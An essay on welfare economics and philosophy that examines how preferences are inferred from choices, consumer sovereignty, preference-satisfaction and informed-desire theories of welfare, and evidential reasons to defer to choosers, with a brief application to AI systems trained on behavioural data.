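# Preference satisfaction, consumer sovereignty and the inference of human values from choices

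## Welfare, preference and choice, and the three premises that connect them

Welfare economics evaluates policies and markets by how well off they leave people. Welfare economists look at what people choose, or predict what they would choose, and conclude that a person is better off with whatever she would pick. They rarely ask people how their lives are going. The economist Douglas Bernheim wrote in 2016 that this had been the dominant approach for well over half a century. It infers a person's preferences from her choices, and her welfare from those preferences. Many AI systems now depend on a similar inference, since their developers train them on clicks, ratings and other records of what people do.

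Welfare, or well-being, is how well a life goes for the person who lives it. A preference is a ranking of one option or outcome above another. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* (2006) treats it as an evaluation that always compares at least two things, unlike a plain desire, and that belongs to a particular agent, unlike the claim that one thing is impersonally better than another. A choice is the act of taking one of the options open to a person.

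What a person chooses, what she prefers and what is best for her can be three different things. Suppose an office worker orders lunch from a screen that offers curry, soup and pasta. She likes the curry best, the soup nearly as much and the pasta least. She does not know that the curry contains an ingredient that will make her ill all night. The pasta is already selected when the screen opens and, distracted by a phone call, she presses "confirm" without changing it. She chose the pasta, she preferred the curry, and the soup would have been best for her. This is true on any theory of welfare on which a night of sickness outweighs a slightly nicer lunch.

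In this case the gaps come from ignorance and inattention, but they can also appear when nobody has made a mistake. Fanciullo points out in *On Sense and Preference* that a person may prefer to take on some harm in another's place, and is then worse off for getting what she prefers. He also discusses a case from the philosopher Daniel Hausman: Jill would prefer wine with dinner but drinks water, because she promised her husband to stay sober. She chose against her preference in the sense that the wine attracted her, but not in the sense that, given her promise, she most preferred to drink water. Fanciullo calls the first kind of preference genuine and the second behavioural, and compares the second to the "desire" of someone who goes to the dentist while loathing every minute of it. He argues that behavioural preference is closely tied to choice and genuine preference to welfare. If he is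 right, economists should not expect a single notion of preference to be closely tied to both.

### Consumer sovereignty

Economists call deference to choosers "consumer sovereignty", a term they have used for two different ideas. One is that consumers control what an economy produces, because firms that make what nobody will buy go out of business. The other is that a person's own choices or preferences, rather than an outsider's opinion, should settle what counts as better for her.

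"Consumer sovereignty" originally referred to consumers' control over production. The economist William Harold Hutt popularised the phrase and probably coined it. Desmarais-Tremblay, in *W. H. Hutt and the Conceptualization of Consumers' Sovereignty* (2020), traces it to a manuscript that Hutt circulated privately in 1931 and to his book *Economists and the Public* (1936). In the book, the consumer is sovereign as long as he has not given political institutions the power he holds through his ability to buy or refuse to buy. Hutt drew on an existing comparison between markets and elections. The American economist Frank Fetter had written in 1905 that in a market "every penny gives a right of vote". Hutt also adapted John Stuart Mill's defence, in *On Liberty*, of the individual's sovereignty over himself. The book's reviewer in *The Economic Journal* said he could not work out what consumers'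 sovereignty meant, and the economist Jacob Viner thought "individual" sovereignty would have served Hutt better.

According to Persky (1993), in *Retrospectives*, Hutt was concerned with who should hold power in a free society and paid only passing attention to consumer welfare. He thought that other people shape our tastes, and he disapproved of much popular taste, but he held that a liberal must tolerate tastes he cannot approve. Fellner and Spash (2014), in *The Illusion of Consumer Sovereignty in Economic and Neoliberal Thought*, are hostile to the idea of consumer sovereignty, but they agree that Hutt gravely doubted that consumers know their best interests and that his defence of their sovereignty did not require them to. They also criticise the comparison of spending with voting, because the richest consumers cast millions of votes and the poorest very few. Hutt saw this problem,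 and favoured public education, progressive income taxes and heavy inheritance taxes as part of the remedy.

Later economists used the phrase for a claim that Hutt had not taken up, that the consumer is the best judge of her own welfare. The encyclopedia article *Consumer Sovereignty* defines the principle as a standard that judges an economy by how far it fulfils its consumers' wants, and distinguishes this from freedom of choice. A central authority could discover people's wants by questionnaires, votes or psychological tests and produce accordingly, without letting anyone shop. Or it could decide for itself what to produce and then let people spend their money freely on the results. In the article's example, a television viewer chooses what to watch but may have little control over what is produced, because the sponsor who pays for the programmes responds to sales of the product. Whether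 the programmes are good for the viewer is a separate question. From here on, "consumer sovereignty" means authority over one's own welfare.

### Revealed preference and its consistency condition

If a person's preferences are to determine what is better for her, someone has to find out what they are. In 1938 the American economist Paul Samuelson proposed defining preference in terms of choice, without reference to mental states. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, most economists still take a preference to be something in the mind. But they kept the more modest practice of attributing to a person a ranking that fits her choices, called her revealed preference.

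Some sets of choices fit no ranking at all, and a simple condition catches many of them. If a person chooses *x* when *y* is available, she does not choose *y* elsewhere when *x* is available. Economists call this the Weak Axiom of Revealed Preference. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Preferences* words it slightly more loosely, to leave room for ties, but the two versions come to the same thing for anyone who takes exactly one item each time. Suppose that two people, Ann and Ben, each face four lunch menus:

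| On offer | Ann takes | Ben takes |
|---|---|---|
| salad, sandwich | salad | salad |
| sandwich, soup | sandwich | sandwich |
| salad, soup | salad | salad |
| salad, sandwich, soup | salad | sandwich |

Ann passes because all four of her choices fit the ranking salad, then sandwich, then soup. Ben fails because he chooses the salad over the sandwich in the first row but the sandwich over the salad in the last. The two menus differ only in whether they include the soup, which he doesn't choose either time.

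The condition can miss circular choices when the data are incomplete. A third person might take salad over sandwich, sandwich over soup, and soup over salad. If she chooses only between pairs, she never breaks the rule, since no pair comes up twice. If she is also offered all three together, she must break it. Taking the salad, for instance, would mean choosing it with soup on offer, having earlier taken soup with salad on offer. Real shopping data have many such gaps, because each "menu" is every basket of goods that the shopper could have afforded at the day's prices, and nobody can observe her choice from every such menu. Economists who want a ranking without circles therefore use a stricter condition, the Strong Axiom, which excludes circles of any length.

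Passing the test shows that some ranking fits Ann's choices, but not that she holds that ranking, let alone that it matches what is good for her. She would have made the same four choices if she always took the item whose name comes first in the alphabet. Failing the test does not prove that Ben is confused, because he may have changed his mind between the first lunch and the last, and the test can only be passed with a fixed ranking.

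### The three premises

Getting from choices to welfare therefore takes assumptions that no table of choices can supply. Bernheim sets out the ones on which he takes standard welfare economics to rest:

1. Each of us is the best judge of our own well-being.
2. Coherent, stable preferences govern our judgments.
3. Our preferences guide our choices: when we choose, we seek to benefit ourselves.

Bernheim illustrates this with another lunch, in which a policy will lead a woman named Norma to eat a salad rather than a sandwich. People could argue indefinitely about whether this makes her better or worse off, and some would call it a matter of opinion. The premises let the economist ask instead whether Norma would choose the salad over the sandwich. If she would, the premises imply that she is better off with it. Her choice is a question of fact, which an economist can investigate by looking at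 her past lunches or running an experiment. Bernheim grants that philosophers dispute the premises, but he thinks the practical economist need not be too troubled if the resulting notion of welfare captures important aspects of well-being and people can use it.

The inference uses the premises in reverse order. Norma would choose the salad, so she prefers it (premise 3). Her preference is settled, so it expresses her judgment about lunches of this kind (premise 2). She is the best judge of her own good, so the salad is better for her (premise 1). Each premise supports a different step, so which step fails depends on which premise is false.

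Without the third premise, the economist cannot infer preferences from choices. The premise has two parts, which can fail separately. If Norma took the salad because it was nearest the till, her preferences did not guide her choice. She may instead have taken it because her daughter wanted the last sandwich. In that case her preferences did guide her choice, at least in the sense in which Jill preferred water, but she was not seeking her own benefit, so her choice is poor evidence about what benefits her.

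Without the second premise, it is hard to infer one choice from another. Suppose Norma takes the salad on Monday, when the menu lists salads first, and the sandwich on Tuesday, when it lists salads last. Each choice may sincerely express what she judged best at the time. But there is no single answer to whether she would choose the salad, and neither choice can show whether a policy that changes her lunches for years will do her good.

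If only the first premise is false, the inference fails at its last step. Norma ranks the salad higher, does so every day, and chooses it for her own sake. She may still be wrong about what is good for her, either because she does not know what is in the dressing or, on some views of welfare, because she knows all the facts but cares about the wrong things. The economist can then conclude only that Norma thinks the salad is better for her. Bernheim abandons the second premise and limits deference to judgments that rest on a correct understanding of the options.

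The first premise is also less definite than it looks, since people can accept it for different reasons. One is that welfare consists in getting what one prefers, so Norma only needs to know what she prefers. Another is that welfare is something beyond this, and Norma has better evidence about it than anyone else. Fanciullo attributes the first, bolder position to the received view in economics, which holds that satisfying a person's preferences makes her better off and that her choices reveal those preferences. He suspects that its only attraction may be that it makes welfare measurable. Hausman mostly defends the way economists use preferences to explain and predict behaviour, but he rejects closing the gaps by definition, whether by defining welfare in terms of preferences or preferences in terms of choices.

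Developers who train an AI system on behaviour make a similar inference. They may train a recommender system, the software that selects which videos or products a user sees, to increase clicks, or train a chatbot on people's judgements about which of two answers is better. Some researchers make the inference explicit and work back from behaviour to a numerical score that the behaviour would tend to raise, a method called inverse reinforcement learning. In each case the data consist of choices. A developer who says that the system gives a user what she wants has assumed something like the third premise, and the second as well if the system is to serve her tomorrow. One who says that the system is good for her has assumed the first too. What she chose, what she prefers and what is good for her are three different targets, and a system can meet one without meeting the others. A system trained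 to predict the office worker's order would offer the pasta, one designed to satisfy her preference would offer the curry, and one designed to promote her welfare would offer the soup.

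## The view that welfare consists in getting what one prefers

According to the preference-satisfaction theory, a person's life goes better for her to the extent that the world is as she prefers it to be. Her preference can be satisfied without her feeling satisfied. If she prefers that her old school stay open, and it does, her preference is satisfied even if she never finds out. Fumagalli (2025), in *A Defence of Informed Preference Satisfaction Theories of Welfare*, stresses that on this theory satisfying a preference *constitutes* welfare and is not merely evidence of it. Philosophers usually state the theory in terms of desires, though most of their arguments apply equally to preferences.

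### The case for the theory

Suppose a rich aunt gives her nephew a grand piano. Music leaves him cold, and would still leave him cold if he understood it perfectly and had heard the best of it. It is hard to believe that having the piano is good in itself for him. The philosopher Peter Railton generalized this thought into the principle that what is good in itself for a person must have some connection with what he would find attractive, at least if he were rational and aware. Heathwood, in *Desire-Fulfillment Theory*, thinks that this principle indirectly supports the view that welfare consists in getting what one prefers. The principle rules out goods that would leave a person cold, but it does not imply that everything he finds attractive is good for him. The condition about being rational and aware also suggests that what counts is what people would prefer under that condition, rather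 than what they actually prefer.

The theory explains why a life at sea can be good for one sister and miserable for another, since they want different things. It also explains why some things seem good for everyone. Nearly everyone wants friendship and knowledge, so nearly everyone benefits from them. If friendship were good for all people, whatever they want, it would benefit even a person with no interest in it. Heathwood finds it at least as plausible that such a person would not benefit.

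Hedonism, the view that only pleasure and pain matter to welfare, can also explain the case of the sisters, because they enjoy different things. It has more trouble with goods that make no difference to experience. Parfit (1984), in *What Makes Someone's Life Go Best*, considers a person who strongly wants other people not to deceive him. If they deceive him and he never finds out, his experience is the same as if they had been honest, but he has not got what he wanted. Many people would say that his life has gone worse, as the preference theory implies.

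Parfit also points out that the theory is purely descriptive. It defines what is good for people only by what they want, or would want if they knew more, and an economist can study that without deciding what is worth wanting.

### From a sign of welfare to welfare itself

Before economists adopted this theory, the British economist A. C. Pigou held in 1920 that welfare consists of states of consciousness. He had no direct way to measure these states, so he proposed relating them to money, which he saw he could do only through people's desires and aversions. What someone will pay for a thing shows how much she wants it, which is some guide to how much good it will do her. On Heathwood's account, later welfare economists dropped the states of mind and took welfare to be the satisfaction of preferences. Pigou's measure could be wrong when a person wanted something that did her no good, but this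 kind of error is impossible if welfare is satisfied preference.

The economist John Harsanyi gave the new view its best-known statement in 1977, as the "principle of preference autonomy". He wrote that in deciding what is good or bad for someone, "the ultimate criterion can only be his own wants and his own preferences". In *Individual preferences and social justice*, De Vita rejects the moral outlook that goes with this principle but calls it immensely influential in welfare economics.

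As Fumagalli reports, Harsanyi wanted economists to defer to the preferences people would have if they knew all the relevant facts and were in the state of mind most conducive to rational choice, not to whatever they pick. He also wanted to exclude sadism, envy, resentment and malice. Instead, some other economists now use "welfare" merely as a technical term for a person's preference ranking. That usage is consistent, but when they say a policy raises someone's welfare, they imply nothing about how well her life goes.

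### Objections from what people actually prefer

People often want things because they have the facts wrong. *Why Well-Being Could Not be Preference-Satisfaction*, a Leiter Reports blog post that ridicules economists for holding the theory, gives the example of Richard, who wants Mexican food, eats at a dirty restaurant and dies of food poisoning. He got what he preferred and was much worse off for it. Heathwood answers such cases without changing the theory. He argues that the meal was good in itself for Richard, who very much wanted it, but bad for him overall because it frustrated nearly everything else he wanted. The reply works, and it does not require guessing what Richard would have wanted if he had known about the kitchen. But it makes his welfare depend on all his preferences over his whole life, and his choice of restaurant reveals very little about those.

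Other preferences concern things that seem to have nothing to do with one's own life. Parfit imagines meeting a stranger who seems to have a fatal disease. He feels sympathy and strongly wants the stranger to recover. The stranger does recover, but they never meet again and Parfit never finds out. If every satisfied preference benefits the person who has it, the recovery makes Parfit's life go better, which he finds implausible.

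His remedy, the Success Theory, counts only preferences about one's own life. He tests it on an exile who will never again hear from his children. If the exile wants his children's lives to go well, and an avalanche kills one of them, this does not make his own life go worse. But suppose he wanted above all to be a successful parent, and the education he gave his son has made the son unemployable. Then his own life has gone worse, although he will never know it. But people also care intensely about things outside their own lives, which the theory ignores. Heathwood's example is the sports fan, who surely gains something when her team wins. He suggests counting a satisfied preference as a benefit only if the person is aware that it is satisfied. That gives the right answer for the stranger and the fan, but it implies that a husband's affair does his wife no harm if she never finds out and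 it affects nothing else she cares about.

| Preferences that count | Stranger recovers, unknown to Parfit | Fan sees her team win | Wife never learns of the affair |
|---|---|---|---|
| All of them | Parfit benefits | Fan benefits | Wife is worse off |
| Only those about one's own life | No benefit | No benefit | Wife is worse off |
| Only those whose satisfaction or frustration one is aware of | No benefit | Fan benefits | No harm |

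Each version has one implication that most people would find odd. A theorist who chooses the last version also gives up the advantage over hedonism that the deception case seemed to provide. A few philosophers keep the first version and accept that the stranger's recovery was good for Parfit.

The philosopher Mark Overvold raised a related problem, arguing that simple versions of the theory make self-sacrifice impossible. A voluntary act is what the agent most wants to do, so if she is well informed, the theory implies that the act is best for her. But self-sacrifice is a voluntary, informed act that is *not* best for the person who performs it. The economist Amartya Sen used the term "commitment" for choosing against one's own advantage in this way. One could exclude altruistic and moral preferences from the theory, but devoted parents do seem to benefit when their children flourish. Sobel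 (2009), who is sympathetic to preference theories, grants in *Subjectivism and Idealization* that it has proved difficult to say exactly which preferences bear on a person's own welfare.

Redefining preference does not help either. Hausman (2011), in *Preference Satisfaction and Welfare*, notes that economists use the word for a ranking based on everything a person cares about, so a sacrifice made on principle satisfies her preferences. If the word instead covered only what she would like apart from her moral commitments, then on this view keeping a commitment that conflicts with her preferences would always make her worse off. Hausman thinks that doing right may sometimes be bad for people, but not always.

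Heathwood again answers by adding up satisfied preferences over time. A woman who gives up her career to nurse her brother may be doing what she most prefers, yet over the next twenty years she may satisfy fewer and weaker preferences than if she had refused. If so, she has made a real sacrifice, even on the simplest version of the theory.

However, measuring welfare by adding up satisfied preferences can give implausible results. Parfit imagines someone who offers to improve a woman's life by addicting her to a drug. She will wake every morning with an extremely strong desire for an injection, and will always have a supply at hand. Neither the desire nor the injection is pleasant or painful, though the desire would become very painful if she had to wait more than an hour. She would rather not be an addict, but that preference is weaker than her cravings, which she will satisfy on thousands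 of mornings. The addiction therefore increases the total satisfaction of her preferences, but Parfit finds it absurd to conclude that it benefits her. He also rejects ignoring every desire that a person would prefer not to have, because someone in agony would prefer not to have her desire for the pain to stop, and that desire certainly counts.

Parfit turns instead to "global" preferences, which concern a whole life or a large part of one. The addicted woman globally prefers a life without the addiction, so the addiction is bad for her. But some people have not formed, or cannot form, a preference about their lives as a whole. The problem of self-sacrifice also returns, because if the woman who nurses her brother prefers that life as a whole, the theory again implies that she gave nothing up.

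A better reply, which Heathwood also suggests, is to count only what truly appeals to a person, and not what she is merely disposed to pursue. This is close to Fanciullo's distinction between genuine and behavioural preference. The addict then gains nothing from her injections, and Heathwood can still add up the satisfaction of her other preferences. But an observer cannot tell a craving from a genuine preference just by watching what a person takes.

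Something can truly appeal to a person and still seem worthless. John Rawls imagined a man whose aim in life is to count blades of grass on lawns. Parfit adds that the man knows he could instead do important work in applied mathematics. A defender of the theory can accept that counting grass is best for this man and still find his life unimpressive in other ways. Anyone persuaded by the piano case should take this answer seriously, because mathematics may appeal to the grass-counter as little as music did to the nephew.

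Finally, preferences change. Heathwood imagines a man who wants for years to go skydiving on his fortieth birthday, then dreads it when the day comes. It seems right to ignore the old preference. The philosopher R. M. Hare therefore counted only preferences about what is happening at the time one has them. But if the man will regret for years that he did not jump, that regret seems to matter, and Hare's rule excludes it. Old preferences are also not always easy to dismiss. *Well-Being, Time, and Dementia* describes Rupina, who did not want her life to end in a demented phase. She now has Alzheimer's disease, is happy most of the time and is afraid of dying. If she catches pneumonia, her earlier preference counts against giving her antibiotics and her present one counts in favour.

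Sometimes a choice changes the preference. Bykvist, in *Well-Being and Changing Preferences*, considers someone who knows that if she marries she will prefer being single, and that if she stays single she will prefer being married. Parfit would compare the strength of the two preferences. If he would be mildly glad to have gone to a party, but very glad to have stayed at home reading *King Lear*, then the evening at home is better for him. This comparison requires a scale for how strongly a person would feel in two different lives, and it gives no answer when the strengths are equal.

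### Replacing actual preferences with informed ones

Most defenders of the theory have answered at least the objection from false beliefs by asking what a person would prefer if they were better informed. Henry Sidgwick considered a version of this idea in the nineteenth century, in which a person's good is what they would desire if they had a perfect forecast, "emotional as well as intellectual", of what getting it would be like.

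The philosopher Richard Brandt, who did most to revive the idea, proposed a test he called cognitive psychotherapy. By this test, as Loeb (1995) explains it, a desire is rational only if it would survive the fullest possible criticism by facts and logic. *Brandt's Definition of "Good"* (Velleman 1988) discusses Brandt's example of a Harvard professor with a job offer from Los Angeles. The professor would prefer the new job if the thought of leaving Harvard did not appal him. If cognitive psychotherapy would remove that aversion, the aversion should not count against the move.

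James Griffin saw that informed preferences cannot simply replace actual ones. If he fully appreciated caviar he might want it, but giving him caviar now would do him no favour, because he lacks the training to enjoy it. Railton's version avoids this difficulty by treating the informed self as an adviser. For the office worker who liked the curry best and did not know that it would make her ill, it works like this:

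1. Start with the worker as she is, with her own tastes and plans.
2. Give her all the facts about the three dishes, vividly enough for her to imagine the night of sickness as well as believe in it.
3. Correct any mistakes in her reasoning.
4. Ask what this better-informed self would want the actual worker to have.

The adviser would want her to have the soup, so the soup is what is good for her.

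This answers the objection about false beliefs, but it is much less effective against the others. Parfit could know everything about the stranger's illness and still want him to recover. The woman who nurses her brother may understand exactly what she is giving up, and Bykvist's chooser already knows how she will feel.

### The costs of full information

Sobel (1994), in *Full Information Accounts of Well-Being*, argues that the approach is unworkable. To compare two lives, the adviser must know what each is like from the inside, and perhaps no single person can know this about all of them. For example, someone who has already experienced many possible first kisses can no longer find out what another would be like for a person who has never kissed anyone. *Against utilitarianism*, Gwern's online summary of Sobel's argument, considers two kinds of adviser. One lives the lives in sequence and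 remembers them, so memories of the earlier lives spoil the later ones. The other forgets each life before starting the next, and so needs some method of combining verdicts that may conflict.

Rosati (1995), in *Full Information Accounts of the Good*, describes the ideal as a "birds-eye point of view" that takes in the viewpoints of all the people one might become. Norlin (1995), reviewing her article, gives the example of a choice between a life of sympathetic attention to others and a life of resolute obtuseness. Only a certain sort of person can appreciate either one. An adviser who could appreciate both would have to be so changeable that it had no character of its own on which to base a preference.

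Norlin objects that Rosati shows only that such an adviser is hard to imagine, not that one is impossible. Gwern suggests that the adviser need not be infallible. That is sensible for a real adviser, but it does not help a theory on which the adviser's preference *makes* something good for the person. If the adviser can be mistaken about her good, her good is something other than what the adviser prefers. A commenter on Gwern's summary has a better answer, which is that if equally well-informed versions of a person would disagree about two lives, perhaps neither life is better for her. The theory then survives, but it gives no guidance on some of the choices that matter most.

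Rosati also asks why the actual person should care what her adviser wants. Norlin gives the example of a person who freely points out her friends' faults. Her adviser must be able to empathise with the friends to grasp how much this hurts them, but if the person herself has no empathy, the adviser's wishes may leave her unmoved. The case of the piano then counts against the repair, because the theory began from the thought that a person's good cannot leave her unmoved. Beaulieu, in *The normative authority of our fully informed judgments*, replies that a person's motives include her ideals, so the adviser can speak for the person she hopes to be. Sobel, who by 2009 was defending informed desires, observes that visitors to a town ask local people where to eat, and do not find the preferences they would form with better information alien. This is convincing when the visitor lacks only knowledge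 of the restaurants, but much less so when grasping the information would require a change of character.

An adviser might also despise the ignorant person she is advising and wish her ill. As Heathwood points out, stipulating that the adviser wants only what is good for the person would make the account circular, since "good for her" is what the account was supposed to explain.

The philosopher David Enoch suspects that anyone who improves people's preferences before consulting them is relying on a hidden standard of value. We replace a watch's battery because we want the watch to match the time, which does not depend on the watch. If the watch's reading determined the time, a flat battery would not matter, because any reading would be correct. Similarly, improving preferences makes sense if they help us detect what is good for people, but it is not clear why they would need improving if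 they create what is good for people.

Sobel answers that the information gives a person a more accurate idea of the option. Someone who wants to discover her favourite ice cream should clean her palate between flavours, and she can do this without any view about which flavour she ought to like best. A woman may long to marry her high-school sweetheart without realising that they are incompatible. In a sense, she wants the marriage she has imagined rather than the one she would actually have.

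This seems a good reason for correcting mistakes about the options, but it does not justify other corrections. The grass-counter may know exactly what mathematics would be like and still prefer counting grass. A theorist who insists that the grass-counter would change his mind if he were *really* informed, or who excludes malicious preferences as Harsanyi did, is relying on something other than information. According to Parfit, Sidgwick recognised this problem. He gave up the purely factual account and held that a person's good is what he would desire if his desires were in harmony with reason.

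### Fumagalli's defence of a more modest version

Fumagalli tries to keep the requirement that preferences be informed, but asks for less information so that it doesn't depend on an impossible adviser. He rejects "ideal" theories, which appeal to what people would prefer with complete information and unlimited cognitive abilities, and thinks Rosati, Sobel and Loeb have refuted only those. On his "informed" version, preferences can count even if they are incompletely informed and partly inconsistent. How much a person must know may depend on who she is and what she is choosing, but somebody still has to decide how much is enough. If "enough" means enough for her to prefer what is good for her, Enoch's objection applies again.

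Fumagalli defends the informed version against five objections. The economist Robert Sugden and others deny that an "inner rational agent" with coherent preferences lies behind people's muddled choices. If informed preferences are meant as real attitudes, there is no general reason to think that people have them. If they are only hypothetical, they may have little to do with the actual person's welfare. Fumagalli answers the complaint about psychology by pointing out that economists can check whether preferences are consistent and rest on accurate information without supposing that anyone has an inner agent.

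He argues that informed preferences are also relevant to welfare because satisfying them tends to give people higher "welfare-relevant payoffs". This comes close to assuming what he needs to prove. If welfare is the satisfaction of informed preferences, the claim is true by definition. If the payoffs are something else, then they are the measure of welfare, not the preferences. One of his examples is more convincing. Someone with circular preferences among salad, sandwiches and soup could pay a little for each of three swaps and end up with the soup she started with. This gives her a reason to give up one of the three preferences, but the example does not show which one.

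Others object that economists cannot reconstruct informed preferences reliably, because they can resolve the same inconsistent choices in several ways. Fumagalli replies that people often make a core of consistent choices, and that in experiments they are willing to revise circular choices when they notice them. Researchers can also test whether people understand the options, or track their eyes to see whether they looked at all of them. Where a person's willingness to pay varies with the presentation, an economist can at least state a range. This is a good reply to part of the objection, but if someone's range for a new bus service runs from £4 to £9 a month, and the service costs £6, the economist cannot say whether it would make that person better off. Fumagalli concedes that inconsistency sometimes prevents reconstruction altogether, but thinks this is rare.

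Fumagalli's reply is weakest against the objection, raised by Hausman and the philosopher Richard Kraut, that preferring something does not make it good, however well informed one is. He answers that most cases are uncontroversial, that every theory of welfare has disputed cases, and that defenders of informed preferences can disagree among themselves about people like Parfit's stranger. These points are true, but in the uncontroversial cases informed people prefer things that nearly every theory counts as good for them, such as health, so those cases fit just as well with the view that informed preferences are good evidence of welfare. Fumagalli objects that nobody can tell when preferences are good evidence without some theory of welfare. That is a difficulty for his opponents, but it does not show that his own theory is true.

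Critics also object that economists use "preference" in incompatible senses, sometimes for a pattern of choices and sometimes for a mental attitude. Fumagalli replies that different senses suit different purposes. His reply is reasonable for building models, but less so for a theory of what welfare is. When Jill kept her promise and drank water, she satisfied her preference in one sense and frustrated it in another. Whether the water was better for her cannot depend on which sense suits the economist's model.

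The last objection is that economists should replace preferences with something more fundamental, such as the basic desires from which people reason, or measurements of the brain. Fumagalli's reply largely succeeds. People's basic desires may be too vague to settle what is best for them, and theorists disagree about which desires are basic. Similar brain processes can lead to choices with very different effects on welfare. Economists can also build the distinction between basic and derived attitudes into their account of preferences.

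### What choices alone leave out

Suppose two customers order the same curry every Friday, and it contains far more salt than either thinks. One worries about her blood pressure and would stop ordering it if she knew. The other would not care. Their order histories are identical, but on the informed version of the theory, the curry is good for only one of them. To tell them apart, an economist needs to know what each believes and what each would want if she knew the truth.

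Heathwood counts only actual preferences, which avoids the question of what customers would want if they knew about the salt. But the economist must then add up each customer's preferences over her life, weighting them by strength and leaving out mere cravings, and a list of lunches does not contain the information needed for that either.

The restaurant could print the salt content on the menu and see who still orders the curry. Those choices would be more informative, but somebody would first have to decide that salt was one of the facts customers needed to know.

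## Reasons to defer to choosers: what they know and what they are owed

A waiter may bring customers the dishes they order because he thinks they know their own appetites better than he does, or because he thinks the choice is theirs to make, even when they order badly. He can hold either view without believing that welfare consists in getting what one prefers. An economist can defer to people's preferences for the same reasons. Thoma (2020), in *On the Possibility of an Anti-Paternalist Behavioural Welfare Economics*, points out that one can appeal to the value of autonomy, or to humility about what is good for someone else, while accepting that people may be mistaken about their own good.

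The epistemic reason to defer to choosers is that their choices are evidence of what is good for them. If a customer orders the curry, it is probably good for her. The ethical reason is about how others should treat her, and it gives a waiter reason to bring the curry even if he is certain that she has made a mistake.

### What choosers know

John Stuart Mill gave the best-known version of the epistemic reason in *On Liberty* (1859). He argued that society may use force against an adult only to prevent harm to others, never merely for his own good, partly because ordinary people have "means of knowledge immeasurably surpassing those that can be possessed by anyone else" about their own lives. An official who overrules them has to rely on generalizations, which may be false, or true of most people but not of the person concerned. For example, most retired people may be happier living near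 their relatives, but a man who moved away to avoid his relatives would not be.

Mill also described each individual as the person "most interested in his own well-being". This point about motive can hold even when someone else knows more than the chooser. A financial adviser may understand pensions far better than her client and still recommend the fund that pays her a larger commission.

The economist Friedrich Hayek based his case for liberty mainly on ignorance. He thought that outsiders, and social planners above all, can never learn most of what choosers know. Suppose a commuter drives to work because the bus runs late on Thursdays, when she has to collect her son at four. No transport planner knows this, but she can act on it without explaining it to anyone.

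Bernheim adds that experience is private, so people know how they feel and others can only guess. A planner could in principle find out about the bus and the son, but he couldn't feel what the commuter feels while she waits. Still, privacy gives choosers less of an advantage than it seems to, because they need to know how they *will* feel. Someone who has eaten the same soup a hundred times can predict this very well, but someone deciding whether to have an operation has never felt its after-effects. A surgeon who has never felt them either may still predict them better after listening to five hundred former patients.

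### Preferences as evidence

Hausman and McPherson (2009), in *Preference Satisfaction and Welfare Economics*, build a defence of welfare economics on the epistemic reason. Analysts who weigh the costs and benefits of a policy estimate what people would pay for its effects, take this to show what people prefer, and measure welfare by how far people get what they prefer. Because of altruistic and mistaken preferences, Hausman and McPherson deny that welfare *is* the satisfaction of preferences, but they think the analysts can do without that claim:

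1. If a person is concerned with her own interests, and is a reasonably good judge of what will serve them, her preferences reliably indicate what is good for her.
2. In some circumstances, people meet both conditions.
3. In those circumstances, economists can therefore use people's preferences as evidence of their welfare, whatever welfare consists in.

This evidential view requires only that people are sometimes reasonably good judges of their own well-being, which is a weaker assumption than Bernheim's premise that each of us is the best judge. Enoch's objection to improving people's preferences before consulting them also does not apply, because preferences serve here only as a way of detecting what is good for people.

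Hersch's *Can an evidential account justify relying on preferences for well-being policy?* divides the condition of good judgment into two parts. A chooser must have true beliefs about her options, and she must be competent to judge which of them would be better for her. Hersch imagines someone drinking from a glass that contains arsenic. If she doesn't know about the arsenic, she has false beliefs about her options. If she knows, and drinks because nothing else will convince the authorities that the water supply of millions is poisoned, she isn't pursuing her own interests. Either way, her drinking doesn't show that the drink is good for her. A man who knows what hours a prestigious job involves, but misjudges how much the prestige will do for him, has true beliefs about his options but isn't competent to judge which is better for him.

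Hersch also mentions a smoker who correctly judges that she would be better off if she quit, but keeps smoking out of weakness of will. If she would prefer, all things considered, to have quit, her preference is good evidence about her welfare but her choice is bad evidence. An economist who sees only her cigarette purchases will draw the wrong conclusion. The evidential view connects preferences to welfare, so applying it to shopping data also requires the premise that preferences guide choices.

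Hausman (2012), in *Why Satisfy Preferences?*, argues that the best reason to satisfy people's preferences is that they are sometimes good evidence of what will benefit people. When preferences are not good evidence of this, he argues, there is little reason to satisfy them.

According to Hersch, Hausman thinks economists can tell whether people are good judges of their own welfare without saying what welfare is. They can rely on platitudes, such as that enjoyment makes people better off and illness makes them worse off. A hedonist can accept these, and so can someone who thinks that welfare is satisfied preference. The platitudes hold only when other things are equal. A weekend off is usually better for a person than a weekend at work, but perhaps not if she would earn a million dollars by working.

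On Hersch's charitable reading, economists who already have the platitudes, such as that enjoyment is good and illness is bad, can still learn from people's choices. The platitudes settle the obvious cases, where economists can check whether people choose well. If people do, economists can rely on their choices in similar cases that the platitudes don't settle. For example, no platitude settles whether school uniforms should be made of cotton or polyester. But if parents reliably avoid clothes that give their children a rash, their choice between two comfortable fabrics is probably a fair guide too.

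### Whether the evidence is good enough

Sarch (2015), in *Hausman and McPherson on Welfare Economics and Preference Satisfaction Theories of Welfare*, thinks this defence is unfinished. Even if preferences are some evidence of welfare, Hausman and McPherson still have to show that self-interested preferences are reliable enough, or are in some other sense the best evidence there is.

Being the best evidence available and being reliable enough to use are separate requirements. A ship's only barometer is the captain's best evidence about the weather, but it may be too inaccurate to sail by. A barometer that is accurate enough to sail by may still be less reliable than a radio forecast. How reliable preferences have to be also depends on what the economist is using them for. A rough guide may be enough for choosing the colour of a town's buses, but not for deciding whether to close its hospital.

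Sarch's challenge also shows how much the argument depends on the condition of good judgment. A person can care a great deal about her own interests and still pursue them badly. If "a reasonably good judge" just means someone who tends to prefer what is good for her, the first step of the argument is true by definition, and the argument's success depends entirely on how often people fit that description.

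Hausman can reply that he and McPherson call their defence of welfare economics partial, and that economists can assess people's judgment one kind of choice at a time. People buy lunch often and soon find out whether they like it, so they have many chances to correct their mistakes. They choose a pension once or twice in a lifetime and discover the results decades later. Their lunch orders may well be good evidence of what benefits them, and their pension choices poor evidence.

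It is harder to show in this way that people's preferences are the *best* evidence of their welfare. Records of what people buy are cheap and plentiful, so they can be worth using even when better evidence exists. But if a health department has good data on how patients fare after two treatments and uses patients' initial preferences instead, it needs a reason other than concern for their welfare.

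### Whether an agnostic can choose between measures

Hersch raises a different objection. Even if preferences are good evidence of welfare, platitudes also support other measures. Most people would agree that a person can usually tell how well her life is going, so economists could ask her how satisfied she is. They could also look at life expectancy, literacy or crime. If the measures conflict, an economist who has no view about what welfare is cannot say which to follow.

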